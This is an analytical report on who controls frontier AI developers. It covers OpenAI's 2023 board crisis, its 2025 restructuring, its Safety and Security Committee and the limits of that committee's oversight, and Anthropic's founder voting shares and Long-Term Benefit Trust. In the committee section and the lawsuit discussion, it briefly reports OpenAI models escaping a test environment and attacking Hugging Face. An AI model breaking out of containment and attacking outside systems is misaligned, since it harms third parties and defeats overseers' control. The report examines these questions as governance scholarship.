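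Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Her testimony is second-hand evidence of what the two men said.

By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed in a deposition that hiring the whole staff would have cost about $25 billion, to cover their pay and the shares OpenAI had promised but not yet given them. That same weekend, according to Sutskever, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over leadership of OpenAI. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed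 the idea, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. Employees responded on Monday with a letter to the board, and by the end of the day 747 of the 770 had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

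Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the letter's closing passage, in which the employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone, unless all the directors resigned, two new lead independent directors joined the board, and Altman and Brockman returned. They also complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their decision. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter.

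Investors had no vote, but they also pressed for Altman's return. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft had signalled it would not oppose his return. On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, and proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. OpenAI announced his return that night.

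Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. In messages to staff on 29 November, OpenAI confirmed the new board and said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. He did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board set up a committee of Taylor and Summers, who hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, and that its public statement had described its reasons accurately. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that they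 had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the investigation's full report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. Taylor and Summers also got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, which gave them a reason to hope that the review would support it, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The criticism of the dismissal process is easier to trust because Sutskever, a director who voted for the dismissal, agrees with much of it. He testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

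WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors could still have cared a great deal about safety. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". A director who distrusts the chief executive may have no complaint about any particular model, but she cannot rely on his word that the next one is safe.

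### Why the staff revolt succeeded

Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's employees a way to leave together for one new employer. The revolt had begun before the offer existed, when Pachocki and others resigned on Friday. In an email that weekend, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described a "whole horde" of employees who were telling Altman and Brockman that they would resign. But the offer made the threat more credible than it would have been if hundreds of people had threatened to quit separately with no job waiting. This seems to be why the letter mentioned Microsoft's assurance. The texts, the prepared subsidiary and Nadella's testimony make this the best documented of the explanations, though nobody can know whether the staff would have given way if Microsoft had not intervened.

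Microsoft plainly had some influence over the choice of directors, but how much is less clear. The messages in GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* show Nadella and Scott rejecting possible candidates, and Nadella testified that he objected to two of them because of their ties to competitors. He also said that the board could have ignored his views and that Altman had started the discussion. Neither of the two joined the board, but Summers did, even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky".

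Money may explain why so many employees signed. The motive was probably widespread, but there is little direct evidence for it. Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and the dismissal seemed likely to destroy a valuation that Time put at more than $80 billion. Comparing employees who had a lot of equity with those who had little reveals almost nothing, because 97% of the staff signed and only 23 people did not. Messages that employees sent one another that weekend would be better evidence. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his own equity, but this is one person's account of his own motives. Microsoft's plan to match unvested equity suggests that its executives, at least, expected money to matter.

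The board clearly failed to explain its decision. Staff complained about this in their letter, and Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. A detailed explanation on Friday might have divided the staff before they united behind Altman, but it is unclear how much it would have helped. Sutskever had written the memo against Altman and Murati had supplied much of its evidence, yet by Monday both were calling for the board to resign. Knowing the evidence was not enough to keep them on the board's side, though by then they may simply have been trying to save the company from collapse.

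The remaining explanation is that the directors lacked legitimacy with employees. This risks being circular, because the revolt is the main evidence for it. A survey of staff views of the board from before 17 November would settle the matter, and none has come to light. But some evidence is independent of the revolt. Sutskever said that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and that Toner did not always attend those in person. Employees who worked with Altman had little reason to trust the directors' judgement over his. Yet Sutskever, who worked there every day, had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

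The letter also shows what kind of legitimacy the directors lacked. Employees asked for new independent directors and accused the existing ones of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission". In Suchman's terms, they still took having a board for granted but no longer gave its members their moral approval. They may also have followed Altman personally, as Weber's account of charismatic authority suggests. But they had a job offer when they wrote the letter, so it is impossible to tell from the letter alone whether they acted out of devotion to him or fear of what would happen to the company without him.

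### Authority over a company that could leave

The directors kept their formal authority throughout, removing one chief executive and appointing two more within three days. But they could not make the researchers work for either replacement, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computing power. Employees had signed agreements that set out whose interests the company served, but these did not oblige anyone to stay.

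In principle, the directors could have refused to reinstate Altman. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but he was certain that this was not one of them.

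Holding out might also have defeated the board's purpose. Altman and most of the staff would have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. The directors would have kept control of a company with few employees but lost whatever restraint they had over the people building the models. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later cited the episode when it asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company had gained effective control of the nonprofit.

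Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that directors appointed to guard a mission can end up achieving the opposite of what they want (described in Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*). Their main examples are OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent directors refused to renew its Israeli licence, but its parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there. At OpenAI, Fried points out, Altman is still in charge, while the directors and several leading researchers who worried most about safety have gone. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

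Fried's description of what followed is largely fair, but his conclusion that the dismissal made OpenAI less safe depends on a guess about what would have happened if the board had kept Altman. By the paper's count, only three companies have given mission guardians the power to override investors, and the third, Anthropic, has not yet faced such a test. The OpenAI case also combines the board's weak position with its poor handling of the dismissal. The directors relied on evidence they had barely checked, gave the company's largest investor a few minutes' warning and appointed an interim chief executive who soon wanted her predecessor back. They might have done better if they had first investigated and secured the support of senior staff, but secrecy had seemed necessary because Sutskever feared that Altman would stifle any open discussion.

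Dismissing a popular chief executive is also one of the hardest things a board can attempt. Employees have far less reason to resign if the board asks for another month of tests on a model. The public may never hear of such a delay if the board obtains it in private, so the known cases probably make these boards look weaker than they are.

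## What can OpenAI's nonprofit now require of the company?

At least two private delays of this kind at OpenAI are now publicly known. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026) found the statement in the trial transcript. Kolter added that the committee had delayed models many other times just by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had objected.

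The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit. The committee's authority over the business, OpenAI Group, now rests on the restructuring agreements of October 2025: a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), and a Statement of No Objection from Delaware's attorney general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) gives the main terms of the Delaware statement.

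### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

Delaware and California both had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed letting its business run itself as a public benefit corporation (PBC), leaving the nonprofit with charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Under pressure from both attorneys general, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

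The nonprofit still ended up with less power than before. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old and new arrangements. Until 2025 the nonprofit controlled the management of the business, its mission came before profit in every decision, and it had a right to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Now the mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security, and the nonprofit no longer has the right to profits above the caps or the promise that it would govern AGI.

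In return, the Foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, then worth about $130 billion. Its earlier stake was reportedly about 2%. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not published the full terms of the warrant or of the old profit caps.

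### Class N shares

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its own class of shares, Class N, which gives it the right to appoint and remove Group's directors. Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission or its governance guidelines, sells material assets, issues more Class N shares, or creates most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. It also needs approval for any change to its charter that would particularly disadvantage the Class N holder.

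These powers let the Foundation choose people and block changes, but not set Group's budget, cancel a product or decide how the company lobbies. In 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss Sam Altman directly. Today it would have to persuade Group's directors to dismiss him, or replace them with directors who would.

Other shareholders can also remove Group's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's certificate of incorporation, they can do so with a two-thirds shareholder vote, but can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% when the restructuring closed. If every share counts equally and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others need about 67 of the remaining 74 percentage points, which they could not reach without Microsoft.

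Even if a vote succeeded, the shareholders could not choose the replacement, since only the Foundation can appoint one. They could remove three of the nine directors in a year. That would leave them far from controlling the board, but a director who expects to be one of the three has a reason to keep large investors happy.

### The mission-only rule

A PBC's directors normally have to balance different interests, but the restructuring agreements say that OpenAI Group's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On those issues, they may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

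The rule removes one reason to rush but leaves others. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director can argue in good faith that an early release serves that mission. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has presented broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe. A director could also argue that the company needs revenue to stay at the frontier, where it can influence how others build AGI. Someone reading the minutes would struggle to distinguish this argument from an ordinary commercial one.

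Some critics think OpenAI has also weakened the mission itself. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* found that the mission statement on the nonprofit's tax form for 2023 said its AI should benefit humanity "safely", and that the form for 2024 left the word out. This has limited bearing on the mission-only rule, because the memorandum takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax form. Delaware's attorney general described that mission in October 2025 as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

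The agreements also commit Group to publishing the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles OpenAI adopted in 2018. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in Group's certificate of incorporation.

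### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The SSC oversees the whole enterprise's "safety and security processes and practices" for developing and deploying models. It can require measures to reduce risk, and it can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and Group gives the committee "an effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety and security.

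The agreements are less clear about what the committee can do before a release. They put the development of models under its oversight, but the only drastic measure they specify is halting a release. The approval right may also cover a training run or a dangerous internal test. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority. This matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

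The committee's basic power to halt releases is fairly secure on paper. The memorandum says the SSC "has and will continue to have" it, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. But the Foundation can make other material changes to the committee's authority just by giving California advance notice. It could therefore narrow the undisclosed parts of that authority, and the public might never find out.

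Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, because he gave it under oath and delays cost the company money. But he did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The committee already had its authority in 2024, so one or both delays may have happened before the restructuring. Nobody pushed back, which could mean that the company accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything the company badly wanted to refuse.

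| The text | What its use depends on | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation keeping its Class N shares | Two new directors joined both boards in July 2026 |
| The Foundation can remove Group's directors | A vote by a board whose members mostly sit on Group's board too | No removal known |
| Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change | Group asking, and the Foundation being willing to refuse | No sign by September 2026 that Group had acted without approval, according to Not For Private Gain |
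| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Which decisions count as safety and security, and how directors read the mission | The rule is in Group's certificate; no decision is known to have turned on it |
| The SSC can require mitigations or halt a release | The committee learning of a danger in time | Kolter's testimony of May 2026 about two formal requests for delay |
| Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | The Foundation asking | No known oversight staff by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain |

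### Directors who oversee themselves

In October 2025, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the boards of the Foundation and the company "virtually identical" and said the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Directors who sit on both boards owe a duty to the mission in their Foundation role, but in their company role they have to weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors is "effectively meaningless".

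The memorandum offers only a mild remedy for this. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The trainers are outside lawyers and the chief compliance officer of OpenAI Group, the company that the Foundation is supposed to oversee.

Some of Group's directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Most directors must be independent, but the board decides for itself which relationships could compromise a director's judgement. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, reports that the chip company Cerebras won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum, and that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras. OpenAI counts D'Angelo as independent. Directors with several reasons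 to want OpenAI to grow may be slow to ask questions that could hold it back. But none of this shows that a director has put a private interest before safety, and a committee deciding whether to block a release is not deciding on a chip contract.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, which might affect the SSC's judgement. This seems one of its weaker points. OpenAI describes a payment that depends on the share price after 15 years, so releasing one model a month early would hardly change the payment, and a disaster in the meantime could wipe it out. The Foundation's ordinary shares are a more immediate concern, because they pay for its grants and their value can fall the day after a delay becomes public.

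### A part-time committee without known staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors who have to judge the work of a company with thousands of employees. They can stop a dangerous model only if someone tells them about it, and unless they have their own staff, that person probably works for the company.

The Foundation has been hiring, but mainly for work other than overseeing Group. In March, Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) listed new leaders for its finances, its operations, and its grants for health, AI resilience and civil society. The AI resilience programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, includes work on making models safer, but Observer describes it as part of the Foundation's giving. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing Group, and the Foundation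 still had no chief executive.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified during Musk's trial that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the Foundation does not need to do itself. Even so, the description was odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can stop the company's releases.

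Under the agreements, Group must provide the people, technology and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. But nothing requires the Foundation's directors to ask for staff, so *OpenAI Report Card* is wrong to claim that the memorandum obliges the Foundation to staff the SSC properly. Group may already be lending the committee employees, but the agreement on services is not public. Borrowed staff would help the committee understand the models, though they would also be reporting on colleagues and managers they would later return to. The lawyer who signed the memorandum for the nonprofit was also deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company.

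The shortage of staff is a bigger problem because it is unclear which decisions concern "safety and security". Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon obviously concerns them. It is harder to say whether a military contract does, or a plan to save money by monitoring internal tests less closely. OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase. If company staff decide what to send to the committee, they also decide in practice which decisions it has power over.

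This problem arose with the attack on Hugging Face. As of September 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the SSC had heard about the security failures that led up to it, although OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. On 16 November, California sued over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside Group and alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight". The state bases its claims on unfair competition and public nuisance law, but the case could still reveal what the committee knew, much as Musk's suit brought out Kolter's testimony.

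### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards as deliberate. In the June 2026 version of its description of its structure, it says the overlap is meant to keep the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance". OpenAI also claimed in October 2025 that the restructuring preserved the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

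A director does not need a vote on Group's board to be well informed about the business. Kolter has no vote, but the memorandum entitles him to attend all the board's meetings and to receive everything it regularly receives, along with any further information it gets about safety and security. Such access is useful because a separate board that met a few times a year might otherwise learn of a risky project only after its launch, as OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT in 2022.

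The restructuring agreements also gave the Foundation a year, until 28 October 2026, to have a second director who serves only on its own board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on Group's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The announcement names Kolter as the committee's chair but does not list its other members.

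Christiano's appointment, seven weeks before the deadline, meets Delaware's version of the requirement, which is that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, do not serve on Group's board. California's version is slightly more open to dispute because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). This could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and OpenAI itself had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, whereas Christiano was a newcomer. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is generally critical of the company, accepts that he met the requirement, and neither attorney general is known to have objected.

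Adding a newcomer, rather than having an existing director leave Group's board, made little difference to the overlap. With Christiano, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. If one of the ten existing directors had stepped down from Group's board instead, eight of the ten would sit on both. In a vote of all 11, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to form a majority.

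They may have more influence on the SSC, which can halt a release without the whole board's agreement. Christiano also has unusual expertise in the risks the committee is supposed to judge, so he knows which questions to ask about a safety test. His reputation does not depend on OpenAI, so his resignation would attract attention. But he kept his government post, and his appointment did not relieve the committee's shortage of time or staff.

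### The outcome of Musk's lawsuit

Musk's suit could have undone the arrangement. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a profitable business, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them. He asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and unwind the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

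On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland decided, after about 90 minutes, that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jury found he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims.

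The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business, and one of them credited it with creating value for the nonprofit. Musk dismissed the ruling as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described this appeal only as a plan. The appeal then under way was in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. It is unclear whether Musk has since appealed the ruling in his own case.

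### The first mission report

OpenAI Group must publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress towards the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware does not require PBCs to report to the public in this way, so the duty comes from the restructuring agreements. If the year is counted from the end of the restructuring, the first report was due in late October 2026, but none was publicly known by early December. This does not prove that OpenAI has broken its promise, because the memorandum sets neither a date nor a format, and the company might count a document with another title as the report.

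A report could also comply with the memorandum but reveal very little about safety. The memorandum calls for an account of progress towards the mission, and OpenAI could fill that with a long description of its medical grants. That would be means–ends decoupling, since the report is meant to let the public judge whether the company serves its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked for details that would be harder to supply for show, including when the SSC delayed a model, how it learned of security failures, how many people support it, and the wording of its contract with Group.

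### If OpenAI goes public

The memorandum contains nothing about a stock-market listing, although reports in September 2026 said OpenAI was planning one for 2027 or sooner. By default, the Foundation's rights would survive a listing. They last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and selling ordinary shares to the public does not require the Foundation to give those up. New investors could not vote the rights away without the Foundation's written approval.

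The Foundation could still agree to weaken its rights over the company. Before a listing, banks and large investors may argue that shares will sell for more if the nonprofit has less control. The Foundation's board would have to respond, and nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board of the company selling the shares. The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before it consents to any change that would end its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The memorandum doesn't let him veto the change, but he could go to court.

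A listing could also weaken the Foundation without any change to its rights. If new share sales reduced its stake from 26% to 15%, removing a director over its opposition would require the votes of about 78% of the other shares, down from about 90%. The SSC's approval right is harder to assess because it depends on a contract that outsiders have not seen. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

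## Who controls Anthropic now that it is listed?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a step OpenAI is reportedly planning too. People who buy the shares get little say in the company, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of its directors and the seven co-founders can outvote all other shareholders on almost everything else that shareholders decide.

### The trust as Anthropic designed it

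Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee would not elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to improve the legal design and look for trustees. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics who gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. Their account is informed but not independent, because all three were Anthropic's outside lawyers, and the firm where Berger and Simmerman are partners also worked on the stock-market listing.

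The five trustees serve one-year terms. The trust's special stock, Class T, carried the right to elect and remove only some of the directors when the company created it in 2023. That number was to grow as certain dates passed and Anthropic raised certain amounts of money, until the trust could elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic said it phased in the power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while checks become more important as the company's effects on society grow.

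The trustees are instructed to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the interests a PBC has to weigh, including those of shareholders. But OpenAI Group's directors may not consider shareholders' interests on safety and security issues. An Anthropic director could therefore openly argue that a month's delay would cost shareholders too much for the risk it avoids, while an OpenAI director could not.

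Class T also entitles the trust to advance notice of some major changes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter from before the listing, found that the trust had to get at least five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with at least half of the total votes. The analysis suggests that a 2% threshold might have been better, though the downsides for the company were unclear. The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger right over some changes, because OpenAI Group needs its written approval to make them. Trustees who only receive notice have to persuade the directors to stop the deal, or replace the directors, before the notice period ends.

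A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to their task. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Morley and colleagues, who say that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The only known enforcers are therefore the company and the investors whose influence the trust is supposed to offset. A member of the public who thought the trustees were neglecting AI risk could not sue them under this provision.

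### What each share can vote on

Under the 2023 design, the founders had no special votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing to give them special votes for the first time, to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. By September, Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

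Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 sets out five classes of common stock. Some carry economic rights, such as a claim to any dividends, while others carry only votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds details about who holds them.

| Class | Holder | What it can vote on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | General shareholder matters, including the directors whom the trust does not elect; 49.9% of these votes in total | Yes |
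| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | The same general matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the authorised board seats | None |

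The Class F share's number of votes adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has about 1,004. If Anthropic then issues another 1,000 Class A shares, the Class F share has about 2,008. New shares therefore reduce the influence of existing public shareholders but not that of Founder LLC.

Some of Anthropic's largest investors, including Amazon, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on ordinary matters. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares with one vote each, but those votes are also part of the 49.9%. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds Class N shares too, so it cannot vote on ordinary matters either. Lichtenberg puts the fund's holding at 846.8 million shares, or roughly 5% of the company.

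### Why four founders are enough

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of them can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no part in the decision.

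The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that after the offering each founder's personal holdings carry 1.6% of Anthropic's total votes. Together the seven founders' holdings carry 11.2%, and adding the 50.1% gives them about 61% of the votes when they all agree.

The founders do not all have to agree. Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish more of its safety test results, and four founders oppose the proposal while three support it. The four direct the Class F share and cast their own votes the same way, for a total of 56.5% against. The other three can vote their personal shares in favour, but even if every other shareholder joins them, the proposal gets only 43.5% and fails.

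The four would own only a small part of the company. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, each founder's roughly 240 million shares are about 1.4%, and four founders together hold less than 6%. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say over Class F. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do so without losing their power, but they will then lose less money if Anthropic's value falls.

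If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The other shareholders would therefore decide when Founder LLC is evenly divided. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final November prospectus, adds that this applies only if enough shareholders take part, and that some of Founder LLC's decisions need more than a simple majority. Dario Amodei does not control the 50.1% alone, whereas at SpaceX one man holds most of the votes.

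The founders can decide most shareholder proposals and fill every board seat that the trust does not. In 2023, Anthropic created a board seat to be filled by its newer investors, so that their views would always be represented. Under the 2026 rules, Class A and Class F shareholders elect all the directors whom the trust does not, and the founders have most of those votes.

The founders cannot use the Class F share to elect or remove the trust's directors, or to make decisions that belong to the board, such as choosing the chief executive. A merger would normally need the support of both the founders and the trust's directors, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The trust's directors could block it on the board, and the founders could do so in the shareholder vote.

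The trust controls a majority of the authorised board seats, but this may not be a majority of the sitting directors. If a board has seven seats and the trust controls four, one vacancy among those four leaves three trust-elected directors and three others. The trust's directors then cannot outvote the others until the trust elects someone to the empty seat.

### What happens when most founders have left?

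The Class F share can remain in place after several founders leave. If four left and the other three stayed in Founder LLC, any two of those three would form a majority and still direct 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

The share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus adds a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The full process takes 540 days, or about a year and a half, though early coverage gave the impression that the share would disappear after the first 90 days. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

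Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the minority of directors, while the trust would keep its right to elect the majority. Class T has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders largely run Anthropic while enough of them remain, after which the trust takes over. That slightly overstates the trustees' role, since they choose directors but do not manage the company, though nobody else would then have as much power over the board.

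Anthropic also planned for a takeover after the founders have gone. KSL reports that once Class F ends, the board would split into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms and one group up for election each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile buyers, but most large American companies have since moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. While the trust exists, someone who bought most of the Class A shares could not elect a majority of directors. Without the trust, the buyer would normally have to win two annual elections to do so, because of the staggered terms.

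According to the filing, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit if Class T passed to someone who did not share the trust's purpose, or ceased to exist. This is weaker protection than the trust provides, because the trust could no longer replace directors who ignored those provisions.

### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it expected to make most changes to the arrangement by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. Because the arrangement was an experiment, Anthropic also included "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The size of the supermajority required would rise as the trust gained more power.

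*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or explained these provisions in enough detail. If a few investors friendly with management could form a supermajority, the trust might keep its powers only as long as it never used them against those investors' wishes. Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The essay hedged its title with "maybe" and did not prove that the trust was powerless, but it was up to Anthropic to supply the missing numbers.

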